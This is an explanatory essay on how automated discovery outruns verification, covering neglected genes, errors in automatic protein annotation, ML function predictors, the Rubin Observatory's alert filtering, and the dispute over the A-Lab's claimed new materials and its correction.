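Biologists face the same problem on a larger scale in animals. *Functional unknomics* (Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of the "unknome", the proteins about which least is known. The database groups proteins into 7,515 families that each include at least one human protein, and gives each family a "knownness" score. A protein's score is the number of functions listed for it in a standard catalogue, weighted by the strength of the evidence, and a family gets the score of its best-known member. The share of families scoring 2 or less fell from 43% to 23% in ten years.

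Rocha and colleagues call this slow, though the share nearly halved. The score may also overstate progress, because it measures how much biologists have recorded about a protein, not how well they understand it. Huntingtin, the protein behind Huntington's disease, has a long list of proposed functions because it has been studied so much, yet its exact role in the cell is still uncertain.

The team used fruit flies to test whether the neglected genes matter. It selected genes that scored 1 or less and occur in flies, humans and most other animals. Of 629 such genes, 358 were available in a ready-made collection of fly stocks, and the team discarded 98 because of a flaw in how the stocks had been made. It targeted the remaining 260 with RNA interference, which greatly reduces the amount of protein a cell makes from a chosen gene.

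For 62 of the 260 genes, all or nearly all of the flies died before adulthood. The researchers ran seven tests on the other 198, covering fertility, wing growth, climbing speed, the handling of damaged proteins and survival under stress. Another 59 genes had an effect in at least one test, bringing the total to 121, or 47%.

RNA interference sometimes affects the wrong gene, so the team rechecked seven of its findings by disabling the genes directly, and confirmed four. Seven is too few for a reliable error rate, but even if half the findings were false, almost a quarter of these neglected genes would still matter in flies.

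Like a phenotypic drug screen, these tests show an effect without explaining how it comes about. Male flies without one of the genes, for example, make normal-looking sperm, but the sperm never build up in the organ where flies store them. This gives a biologist a good place to start looking, but does not explain what the protein does.

### Why familiar genes get most of the attention

Much of the delay in learning what human genes do must come from which genes laboratories choose to study. The volume of results cannot fully explain it. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and biologists have had a nearly complete list since the early 2000s. The number has barely changed since then, while many laboratories have been working on these genes.

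*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the 16% of human genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature on genes in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues could predict fairly well how many papers a gene would have from 15 of its properties, such as its length and how much of its protein cells make. These properties affected how easy a gene was to study with older methods. The predictions became much better when they added the amount of research on related genes in animals such as mice and flies.

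Some of this attention is deserved. The most studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or a low tolerance for damaging mutations, but they receive about 13 times as much attention. The same properties also predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on researching each gene, and adding what was known about the gene's role in disease hardly improved the prediction.

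Scientists often have good reason to choose a familiar gene. Laboratories already have the tools to study it, and earlier findings make new ones easier to interpret. Grant reviewers like to see preliminary data, which seldom exist for little-studied genes. Stoeger and colleagues found signs that working on such genes is a career risk for young scientists. Even grants for exploratory research, which require no preliminary data, produced the same imbalance toward familiar genes.

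Neglected genes are often among the hits in experiments that test the whole genome at once, but researchers leave them out when they summarize and write up their results, according to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays and reporting of results* (2024). *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes* (2020) describes a similar pattern early in the pandemic, when genes that large experiments had linked to the disease received little attention unless scientists had already studied them for other reasons.

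Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at the rate they observed, studying every human gene sufficiently would take at least five more decades. Nobody can say how many treatments we lack because of this delay, since the benefits of research that nobody did cannot be counted. But the delay is partly a choice, and funders could shorten it without new technology.

### How a wrong label spreads

Automatic annotation can also hide a gap in knowledge by filling it with a mistake. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) examined 37 enzyme families that biologists had studied thoroughly in the laboratory. The study checked 7,255 database entries that assigned a protein to one of these families, to see whether each protein had the sequence patterns and key amino acids that the function requires.

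In Swiss-Prot, a database that experts check by hand, almost no labels were wrong in most of the enzyme families. In three databases that relied mainly on software, the average error rate ranged from 3% to 63%, depending on the wider group of enzymes. In one of these three databases, almost none of the entries submitted in 1993 were wrong, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 were. These figures do not apply to proteins in general, because the families were harder than most to label, each having close relatives that carry out different reactions. About 85% of the errors gave a protein a more specific function than the evidence supported.

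Errors spread because programs copy labels from entries whose own labels were copied. If a copy of a correct label has a 95% chance of being correct, a label copied ten times in succession has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of still being correct. Schnoes and colleagues found one protein labelled as the enzyme mandelate racemase that was almost certainly a different enzyme, and 11 very similar proteins with the same wrong label.

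Correcting the first entry would not have corrected the other 11, because databases often do not record where a label came from. Some databases are also archives, in which an entry belongs to whoever submitted it. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong entries, 96% still had the same label.

Later studies suggest that the problem persists. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations*, tested 122 proteins from one class of enzymes in the laboratory, and inferred that at least 78% of the class probably had the wrong label. That is an extreme case. Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, studied a more typical set of proteins, from ten bacterial genomes whose automatic labels experts had revised by hand using published experiments. The experts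 had changed about a quarter of the protein names. Roughly half of the changes were only stylistic, but on average 13% of the proteins in a genome received a label with a different meaning.

This 13% includes proteins that had no function listed before and others whose label only became more precise, so it is not an error rate. It also leaves out mistakes about proteins that nobody has studied in the laboratory, because no expert could have corrected them from the literature. Caspi and colleagues work on BioCyc, so they were also assessing the value of their own project. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2025) concludes that the extent of error in current databases is still poorly understood.

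Wrong labels can waste a lot of work, because they give researchers less reason to be careful than the label "unknown" does. Caspi and colleagues describe a group of enzymes that release urea but that almost every database listed as releasing ammonia. The mistake spread to numerous research projects before a biologist in Italy noticed it.

### AlphaFold and genome models

AlphaFold's public database contains predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Shape can help reveal function because it changes more slowly than sequence during evolution. Two related proteins may fold alike long after their sequences stop looking similar, so a search by shape can find relatives that a search by sequence would miss.

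In the minimal cell, this helped somewhat. Mushegian and colleagues could make more than half of their new inferences from sequences alone, but for several proteins only the predicted shape gave a useful match. For another protein, AlphaFold predicted with high confidence that one half is shaped like a cupped hand. No known protein has a matching shape, so biologists still don't know what the protein does.

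Other programs predict function directly. One, DeepECTransformer, assigned precise chemical reactions to 453 *E. coli* proteins whose functions its developers had treated as unknown. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked every prediction against the literature and several databases.

| Verdict on the prediction | Number of proteins |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing label | 27 |
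| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| In conflict with existing evidence | 245 |
| Total | 453 |

Only three of the 453 predictions were both correct and new to the database, and published papers had already reported those three functions. The program had labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme, although none of them resembles one. It had also predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that when the program found nothing useful in a sequence, it tended to assign labels that were common in its training data. The developers had confirmed three of their predictions in test tubes, but one of these was the prediction for YciO.

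Newer models use more of the genome. Bacteria often keep genes for the same task side by side, so a gene's neighbours can be a clue to its function, and the model gLM2 is trained on such arrangements. Evo 2, released by the Arc Institute in 2025, was trained on DNA from all the main branches of life and can estimate whether a mutation is probably harmful. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, from the same year, predicts how a change in DNA will affect gene activity. A prediction that a mutation is harmful suggests that a stretch of DNA matters, but researchers still have to find out why.

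Vaccaro, Mengoni and Fagorzi (2026), in *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?*, judge that models like gLM2 greatly increase the number of ideas worth testing but are least reliable for truly new genes, which make up most of the microbial unknome. The models are most useful for extending existing knowledge to unlabeled proteins. They can also help find mistakes. When *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* (2025) applied a machine-learning tool to the enzyme class that Rembeza and Engqvist had studied, the tool did not give the expected label to 86% to 90% of the proteins, although this does not show that the labels it gave instead were right. For genes unlike any that biologists have studied, the models mostly add to the backlog of unconfirmed results.

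Experiments do reduce that backlog. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the number of *E. coli* genes without experimental evidence of a function has fallen from about 1,600 in an earlier count to 738, or 15.5% of the total. They argue that many of the remaining microbial genes may matter only when a microbe lives among other organisms, whereas laboratories usually grow each species alone. Some of the best evidence comes from genes that protect bacteria against viruses. Biologists noticed unknown genes next to known defence genes, guessed that they had a similar purpose, and confirmed by experiment that many did. Ordinary laboratory cultures had not revealed this purpose because they contained no viruses.

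## Survey astronomy: millions of detections a night and few spectra

Biologists can investigate a gene of unknown function whenever they have time, but astronomers have to identify a new point of light while it is still bright enough to study. A supernova, or exploding star, usually fades within months, and some rarer explosions fade within days.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can find such objects faster than astronomers can examine them. It has an 8.4-metre telescope and the largest digital camera ever built for astronomy, and its ten-year survey will cover the southern sky every few nights.

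### From image to spectrum

Each image is normally a 30-second exposure of an area more than 40 times that of the full Moon. Software subtracts an earlier image of the same patch of sky, called a template, to remove everything that hasn't changed. The remaining light may come from a star that has brightened, an asteroid that has moved, an explosion or an error in the subtraction. If it stands out clearly from the noise, the software sends an alert giving the location and brightness of the change. This takes about two minutes, according to the University of Nova Gorica's *An Avalanche of Cosmic Events* (2026).

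The alerts go to "brokers", software systems that sort them for astronomers. Rubin Observatory lists seven that receive the full stream. A broker compares each alert with catalogues of known stars, galaxies and asteroids, and uses machine learning to estimate what kind of object it is. Astronomers then select alerts using sets of rules called filters. A simple filter might pass only objects that are brighter than a certain limit, appeared less than six days ago and have two earlier detections.

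In *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy*, Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues (2025) report that programs can tell real changes from subtraction faults with more than 99% accuracy. But as with false hits in a drug screen, even a 1% error rate would produce 100,000 errors in ten million alerts. People usually look through the objects that pass a filter and choose a few for another telescope to observe, ideally with a spectrograph.

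Rubin measures brightness through six coloured filters, which gives only a rough idea of an object's colour. A spectrograph spreads the light out by wavelength. Each chemical element absorbs and emits light at known wavelengths, so the lines in this spectrum show what the gas contains. Their width shows how fast the gas is moving, and their shift towards the red gives the distance of a far-off galaxy. The explosion of a white dwarf, the small dense remnant of a star, can brighten and fade in much the same way as a supernova caused by the collapse of a massive star. A strong silicon line identifies the white dwarf, but astronomers still disagree about what sets such explosions off.

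### How many alerts, and how many spectra

Rubin sent about 800,000 public alerts on 24 February 2026, the first night it issued them. Groff and Suter (2026), in *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine*, said the number should rise to 7 million a night, and the *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) gives a maximum of 10 million. Many alerts come from asteroids and variable stars, and a single supernova can produce dozens, so there are fewer new objects than alerts.

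The first night was also unusual. According to Rubin Observatory's *2026-02-27 Early Operations Update* (2026), the telescope spent that week taking hundreds of images of three fields for which it already had templates, which Rubin's software needs to produce alerts. In May 2026, templates in the best-covered colour existed for 1,444 square degrees, about 7% of the main survey area, according to Rubin Observatory's *Observations*.

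The ten-year survey began on 29 June, according to Rubin Observatory's *Survey Progress*, but a record storm forced staff to evacuate the summit two weeks later. In November the telescope closed for another eleven nights while engineers repaired the camera's cooling system. It reopened on 26 November, and Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports 23,301 good detections from the 17 images processed that week. This figure counts detections rather than alerts sent and covers only one night of observing, but it is far below the design rate. The shortage of spectra that astronomers expect Rubin to cause is therefore still largely a forecast.

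*GOATS* (2026) describes an early test on two nights in February 2026, when Rubin generated about 1 million and then 2 million alerts. The team picked its first target within seven minutes of the alert and had requested all the observations of it within 34 minutes. It followed up 16 objects and obtained spectra of seven. The test was meant to show that the system worked, so a larger effort could have obtained more spectra, though not millions more.

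Before Rubin, astronomers took spectra of roughly one in ten of the transients (objects that appear and then fade) that they reported. The share was much higher for bright ones. The Bright Transient Survey of the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey telescope in California, tries to classify every transient above a certain brightness. Daniel Perley and colleagues reported in 2020 that it had classified 93% of the transients that reached magnitude 18.5 and 75% of those that reached the fainter magnitude of 19.

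Rubin should discover about a million supernovae a year, and *Automatically distinguishing Rubin transients from AGN using variability metrics* (2026) expects spectra for only a few percent of its discoveries. One reason is that discoveries are increasing faster than the telescope time available for spectra. The other is that Rubin's discoveries are faint. *The Via Project* (2026) estimates that only 28% of Rubin's transients will be brighter than magnitude 22.5. An object of that magnitude gives about a fortieth as much light as one of magnitude 18.5, so the same telescope would need to observe it at least 40 times as long. New instruments such as DESI and 4MOST can take thousands of spectra at once, but Rehemtulla and colleagues still expect that the vast majority of Rubin's transients will never get one.

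The number of spectra could rise even as the share of supernovae with spectra falls. If astronomers took spectra of 3% of a million supernovae a year, they would have 30,000 a year, many times what they take now.

### A search that found no kilonova

On 12 November 2025, detectors in the United States and Italy recorded a gravitational-wave signal that seemed to come from two compact objects merging about 300 million light-years away. Noise would produce a signal this convincing about once every four years. If the signal was real, at least one of the objects was almost certainly less massive than the Sun, and theories of how stars die can hardly explain a compact object that light. Such a merger might produce a kilonova, a glow from newly made radioactive elements that fades within days. Astronomers have confirmed a kilonova for only one gravitational-wave event, in 2017.

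The detectors narrowed the source's location only to a region of 1,681 square degrees. Rubin photographed 849 square degrees, an area with a little over a one-in-three chance of containing the source. *Computing hurdles in wide-field target-of-opportunity searches with ZTF and Rubin* (Anand, 2026) gives the number of candidates left at each stage of the search. The table pairs these numbers with the filters in the order the slides list them.

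| Filter | Number left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 million | |
| Image quality | about 160,000 | 1.8% |
| Change in brightness over time | about 5,700 | 3.6% |
| Comparison with catalogues of stars, active galaxies and asteroids | about 1,290 | 23% |
| Inspection by eye | about 70 | 5% |

Anand calls the 8.7 million "alerts", but the public stream did not yet exist. Rubin also had no templates for most of the area. MacBride, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations*, explain that the team used older images from another instrument, the Dark Energy Camera (DECam), which introduced many false detections. The first number probably also includes some objects several times, once for each image they appeared in.

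People looked at about 7,000 small images during the search. None of the roughly 70 final candidates looked like a kilonova. Of these, 32 were in galaxies whose colours suggested they were too far away, and other surveys had detected 15.

The team needed filters to reduce the candidates to a manageable number. After another gravitational-wave event in July 2025, bad weather and other work limited Rubin to one night of images, so the team could not filter out objects based on how they changed. That left about 25,000 candidates per image, far too many to inspect, and the team instead checked objects that other telescopes had found.

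Smith, Nicholl and colleagues (2026), in *The gravitational wave candidate S251112cm*, calculated that Rubin's images were deep enough to show a kilonova like the one in 2017 anywhere in the volume they covered, and one six times fainter almost anywhere in it. Rubin's images and those from the Pan-STARRS telescopes in Hawaii together covered about 80% of the volume where the source probably lay. This is good evidence that the camera would have recorded such a kilonova, but the calculation does not test whether the filters would have kept it.

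### What a filter can discard

The Rubin team required at least three detections, in more than one colour and on more than one night. After removing known stars and active galaxies, it kept fading objects that appeared close to a catalogued galaxy at about the right distance, and any object brightening very fast. These rules are reasonable, but each can exclude real events. The first excludes explosions that fade from view in one night or are visible in only one colour. The search would also miss a kilonova in a galaxy too faint for the catalogues, unless Rubin caught it brightening. A real explosion near the centre of an active galaxy can look like the galaxy's ordinary flickering.

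Later checks may not recover these losses. Smith and colleagues reassessed 269 candidates from three surveys, but for Rubin they started with the 67 that had passed the earlier filters. They could therefore remove objects the Rubin team had wrongly kept, but not recover any it had wrongly rejected. A team can estimate its losses by adding artificial kilonovae to the images and counting how many pass the filters, but only for the kinds of kilonova it thinks to add.

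Filters also depend on theories about what to look for. Smith and colleagues compared the candidates with two models, the 2017 kilonova and an unusually energetic type of supernova. Another supernova, SN 2025adtq, appeared in the search region but was of a different type and failed the brightness test. Some astronomers have suggested that supernovae of its type can accompany mergers of this kind. That idea is unproven, and such a large volume could easily contain an unrelated supernova, so the rejection may well be right. Smith and colleagues discuss the case because other teams had already singled it out. Otherwise, it would have been one of the hundreds of candidates their filter removed without separate discussion.

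A single spectrum ruled out the last remaining candidate, AT 2025alqe. The candidate had faded at a plausible rate in three observations, but nobody had taken a spectrum of its galaxy. In September 2026, ten months after the event, Smith and colleagues observed the galaxy for 43 minutes with the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Lines of hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen put it about 1.5 billion light-years away, nearly five times too far. They could still measure the galaxy's distance then, but it was far too late to get a useful spectrum of the explosion.

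### Sampling and archives

Astronomers can understand supernovae without taking a spectrum of every one. Supernovae of one type have broadly the same physics, so an explanation that works for a few hundred can cover the rest. The same may not be true of unexplained genes, since each could do a different job.

Suppose Rubin finds a million supernovae in a year and astronomers take spectra of 10,000, chosen at random. If 1% of the million belong to some class, the sample will contain about 100 of them, and the estimated share will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. A random sample of 10,000 would give about the same precision if Rubin found ten million supernovae, because precision depends almost entirely on the sample size.

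Astronomers can also use the sample's supernovae, whose spectra are known, to train programs that classify other objects by brightness and colour alone. According to Rehemtulla and colleagues, the resulting collections are already pure enough for very sensitive studies of the universe as a whole.

Archives strengthen the argument, because astronomers can return to old images with new questions. *Tails, Trails, and Transients* (2026) points out that Rubin's images contain information missing from its detection catalogues, including transients that never produced an alert. The comet 3I/ATLAS, the third known visitor from outside the solar system, was in Rubin images from 24 June 2025, a week before another telescope discovered it, but Rubin's team lacked the templates to pick it out at the time. *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data* (2026)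 searches much older images for distant solar-system objects that Rubin has found. *DETECT* (2026) uses archived spectra, matching new transients to galaxies that DESI has already observed so that astronomers know the distance without taking another spectrum.

This case seems right for common objects, for which a falling share of spectra matters little. It is weaker for rare ones. In the example above, the sample would have a 95% chance of including no members of a class of five, and a 37% chance of including none from a class of 100. Real samples are also not random, because astronomers take most of their spectra of bright objects, and a program trained on those may misjudge faint, distant ones. Nor can an archive provide a spectrum of an explosion that faded before anyone took one.

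### Hanny's Voorwerp and the first fast radio burst

Archives sometimes contain objects that nobody was looking for. In 2007, Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was sorting pictures for Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classified galaxies by shape. She noticed a blue smudge near one galaxy and asked about it on the project's forum. Spectra showed that the object, now called Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object"), was a huge cloud of gas at the same distance as the galaxy. The gas was glowing as if lit by something very bright, but nothing visible in the galaxy was bright enough. The leading explanation is that the galaxy's central black hole used to be far more active, and light from that time is still reaching the cloud. Volunteers and astronomers then searched for similar clouds and found about 20.

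The archive worked well here because the cloud will look much the same for thousands of years, so the delay did little harm, and one odd object led to a sample that astronomers could study as a population. But van Arkel found the cloud by noticing something outside the project's questions. A program that only sorted galaxies by shape would not have flagged it, and neither would a system like Rubin's alert stream, because the cloud does not change from one night to the next.

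The first fast radio burst to be discovered lasted less than five thousandths of a second. The Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded it in August 2001 during a search for pulsars, spinning neutron stars that give off regular pulses. Nobody noticed it until David Narkevic, a student working with the astronomer Duncan Lorimer, searched the stored data for single pulses. Lorimer's team published it in 2007. The burst's lower frequencies arrived later than its higher ones by an amount that suggested a source far outside our galaxy.

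Many astronomers were doubtful, partly because Parkes had also picked up similar signals from somewhere on Earth, which researchers traced in 2015 to people opening a microwave oven before it had finished. The doubts faded after another team reported another four distant bursts in 2013, 12 years after the first one reached the telescope. The archived data included the first burst but not its exact position, and by 2007 it was too late to look for an afterglow. Astronomers learned far more from later bursts, including one in 2020 from a highly magnetized neutron star in our own galaxy, but they still do not know whether all bursts have the same kind of source.

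Fast radio bursts probably occur thousands of times a day across the whole sky, so missing one only delayed their discovery. But if an event happens once a decade and nobody takes a spectrum in time, there may be no later example to learn from. The two stories are also a biased sample, because both involve unexpected objects that someone eventually noticed, and any that remain unnoticed in archives are left out.

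### Letting software choose the targets

Part of the selection is already automatic. In 2023, software for ZTF's Bright Transient Survey found a supernova, SN 2023tyk, had a robotic telescope take its spectrum, and published its type without any human action. It has since done the same for more than 200 supernovae. A related program discovered a supernova and had the Swift space telescope observing it six minutes later. The first fully automatic classification came more than five years after the survey began. The system handles only bright objects and publishes classifications only for supernovae of the white-dwarf type.

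Rehemtulla and colleagues want software to take over many more of these decisions. Because telescope time is scarce, they prioritize purity, the share of chosen targets that turn out to be what the astronomers wanted. That makes sense for collecting more supernovae of a known type, but a program that rarely wastes a spectrum may also pass over objects it does not recognize, and astronomers might learn the most from spectra of those objects. Rehemtulla and colleagues add that most research on classifying transients by brightness, and on finding anomalous ones, has used simulated data.

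Some newer programs try to reduce this risk. *Hostless extragalactic transients in Fink* (2026) describes a search for transients with no visible galaxy, most of which the gravitational-wave search would have rejected. It found three candidates in the first Rubin alerts. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) gives each moving object a probability of being a near-Earth object instead of a pass or fail. Among 115,906 short tracks in early Rubin data, the probabilities added up to 166 near-Earth objects, and the true number was 170. With probabilities this reliable, astronomers can estimate how many they will miss if they stop partway down the list. Observatories could also reserve a few spectra for randomly chosen objects, including some that the filters rejected, to measure how often the software is wrong.

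The November 2025 gravitational-wave event also supports letting people overrule the software. It did not meet the automatic criteria for follow-up at either Rubin or Pan-STARRS, because those criteria covered only the kinds of merger astronomers expected. Both teams decided to observe it anyway because it was so unusual.

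## The A-Lab: a robot laboratory and the dispute over what it made

In survey astronomy, software mostly decides where people should look. In a few robot laboratories, software also chooses the experiments, runs them and interprets the results.

An early example was Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues built at Aberystwyth University in Wales to study yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes code for the enzymes involved. Adam's software proposed likely genes, and its equipment grew yeast strains lacking each gene and measured how well they grew. King's team reported in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of the hypotheses. With so few results, the team could do the checking itself, and its manual tests of the proteins from three of the genes agreed with Adam's results.

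The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders, mainly oxides and phosphates, of the kinds used in batteries and ceramics. In 2023 its builders announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but other chemists soon argued that it had made no new ones.

### From computed target to finished powder

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab works. The team first chose 58 targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known compounds and hypothetical ones whose energies researchers have computed. Each target existed only as a computation and was predicted to be stable, or very nearly so, and not to react with air.

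For each target, software trained on published papers proposed up to five recipes, on the principle that similar materials need similar ingredients. Another program chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for several hours, ground the product and put it into an X-ray machine. A neural network then identified the compounds in the product, and another program checked the match and estimated how much of each was present. If the target made up more than half of the product, the lab moved on to the next target. Otherwise, a program called ARROWS3 used the reactions seen so far to propose a better recipe.

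This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. The early recipes kept producing two simpler phosphates that released very little energy when they reacted to form the target, about 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. ARROWS3 found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which released 77 thousandths in the final step, and the resulting product was about 75% target.

### What X-rays can show

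The atoms in a crystal are arranged in a repeating structure. X-rays scattered by them reinforce one another only at certain angles, so a detector that sweeps around the sample records a series of peaks. The angles of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because an atom with more electrons scatters X-rays more strongly. If the sample is a mixture of compounds, the detector records the peaks of all of them superimposed.

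Chemists usually interpret such a pattern by Rietveld refinement. They propose a list of compounds, compute the pattern these would produce, and adjust the spacings and proportions until the computed pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A close fit shows that the proposed mixture could have produced the pattern, but a different mixture might fit just as well.

Disorder makes the problem worse. Two similar metals in a crystal may take fixed positions in a regular arrangement or share the same positions at random. The ordered version usually has a longer repeating unit or less symmetry, which adds peaks or changes their heights. These differences are harder to see when the two metals' ions have similar numbers of electrons. In one of the A-Lab's targets, an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, the tin and antimony ions have 46 electrons each, so the ordered and disordered versions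 can hardly be distinguished with X-rays.

The Materials Project lists its hypothetical compounds only in ordered form, because the standard calculations require a whole atom at each position. Every target the A-Lab received was therefore an ordered crystal, even if the real material would be disordered.

### Forty-one successes and four kinds of error

The lab tried 355 recipes in its 17 days. Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of the 58 targets, or 71%. People made two more by regrinding or reheating samples, which brought the total to 43. The team knew of no earlier reports of synthesis for 52 of the 58 targets. *Nature* published the paper on 29 November 2023.

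Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon posted on the social network X, pointing out serious problems with the A-Lab's results. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University saw his posts and suggested that they collaborate on a fuller analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examines all 43 compounds. For seven of them, the target made up less than half of the product even by the A-Lab's own account. For the other 36, Leeman and colleagues identified four kinds of error.

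| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The computed pattern matches the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| Other chemists had already reported the predicted compound | 3 |

Many compounds suffer from more than one of these, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ from none.

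In the worst of the poor matches, the model left tall peaks unexplained, so the powder contained something else. Without identifying it, nobody could tell whether the target made up half of the powder. The most common problem was missing evidence of order. For a copper magnesium vanadate, the peak that would have revealed order lies at an angle of 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees. Five other targets were ordered versions of lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s.

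Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the successes were probably known, disordered compounds. They accepted that the lab had made three targets as predicted, but they counted no new materials, because other people had reported all three by the time the paper came out.

That is a little harsh in the case of CaFe₂P₂O₉. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, only after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper, so it was arguably new when the robots made it. Leeman and colleagues also had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not present their own fits as final. In several cases the data could not show whether the atoms were ordered, and Leeman and colleagues preferred the known compound because it required no new assumption. The field normally expects anyone who claims a new material to rule out the known ones, but preferring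 the known compound does not prove that the ordered one was absent.

A later check supports the main finding of Leeman and colleagues. In *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe software they wrote to search for known disordered versions of an ordered crystal. It found them for 22 of 35 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making. Most of the 22 were already on Leeman's list, but three were compounds for which Leeman and colleagues had no disordered version.

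### One compound, two readings

Mg₃NiO₄, a magnesium nickel oxide, illustrates the dispute. The A-Lab failed to make it at first. People then reground the product by hand and heated it again, and the team counted the result as a success.

In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate, fixed positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern lacks that peak. The A-Lab team fitted it with a different model, in which the two metals are mixed at random, and got the other peaks in roughly the right places. Because the powder had the intended composition and the same basic structure, the team treated it as the target.

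Leeman and colleagues started from what chemists already knew. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and can mix in any proportion. The edge of the repeating cube shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.2140 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.2031. The share of nickel among the metal atoms should then be

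(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26.

The recipe contained one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. The powder was almost certainly the ordinary mixed oxide, which chemists had studied for decades.

The two sides largely agree about what was in the crucible, but disagree about whether it was the material the lab set out to make. A chemist who only wants a powder containing these elements in these proportions could call it a success, while one who wants the predicted crystal has to call it a failure. Leeman and colleagues insist on the second reading because the order of the atoms affects a material's magnetism, conductivity and other properties that make it useful.

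For other compounds, the measurements are ambiguous. MgTi₂NiO₆ should produce the same peaks, differing only slightly in height, whether or not its magnesium and nickel are ordered. Leeman and colleagues matched the A-Lab's pattern to the known disordered compound plus 2% nickel oxide. A very careful measurement might still reveal the ordered compound, but the A-Lab's eight-minute scan was not designed for that.

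### The correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023. He posted extra data that he said confirmed the compounds, and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better. He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without human help. That fairly describes an engineering experiment, but the paper had also made a claim about chemistry, and readers had no reason to judge that claim less strictly just because a machine had produced the evidence.

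*Nature* published a formal correction on 19 January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues remove one compound, a zinc chromium iron oxide, because the software's training data had included it by mistake. Manual re-analysis of the X-ray patterns confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and was inconclusive for the other four. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in Leeman's count. Independent reviewers examined the new analysis. The journal also dropped "novel" from the paper's title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

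The correction explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original statement that 52 of the targets had no earlier synthesis reports. The corrected paper also counts a disordered version of a target as a success, which resolves most of Leeman's objections by definition. The manual re-analysis confirms that the robots usually made the requested composition in some form.

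In the supplement to the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of each target or of a closely related composition.

| Outcome, including the two compounds made with human help | Earlier report found | None found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as made, including the four inconclusive ones | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| Not made | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The lab apparently succeeded with 38 of the 44 compositions that people had some experience with, and with at most four of the 13 that they had no experience with. Leeman and colleagues dispute all four. These numbers are small, and a compound that nobody has made may be harder to make. Still, an overall success rate of 63% or 71% is a poor guide to how the lab would do with really new materials.

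The critics were right about novelty and the quality of the automatic analysis, but the A-Lab team did show that robots could run for weeks with little help and often find a workable recipe. Leeman and colleagues call that part of the work impressive. The recipes have some value even when the product is a known compound, because the software had not been trained on earlier syntheses of its targets, except for the one compound that the correction removed.

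Checking the A-Lab's results took much longer than producing them. The correction came 782 days after the paper, 46 times the length of the lab's 17-day run. Much of that delay presumably went on correspondence, peer review and editing, so it is a poor measure of how much work the checking took. Leeman and colleagues submitted their critique 62 days after the A-Lab paper appeared. In those 62 days, a laboratory working at the A-Lab's pace could have reported about 150 more compounds. Reviewers had also spent almost five months with the original paper before *Nature* accepted it.

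Corrections can also miss copies of a claim. In PubMed Central, a public archive, the corrected paper's abstract gives the new figure of 36, but the one-line summary below it still says the A-Lab discovered 41 novel compounds.

### When the same system makes and interprets

A tired student could make some of these mistakes, but others are more likely when a single automated system both produces a result and interprets it.

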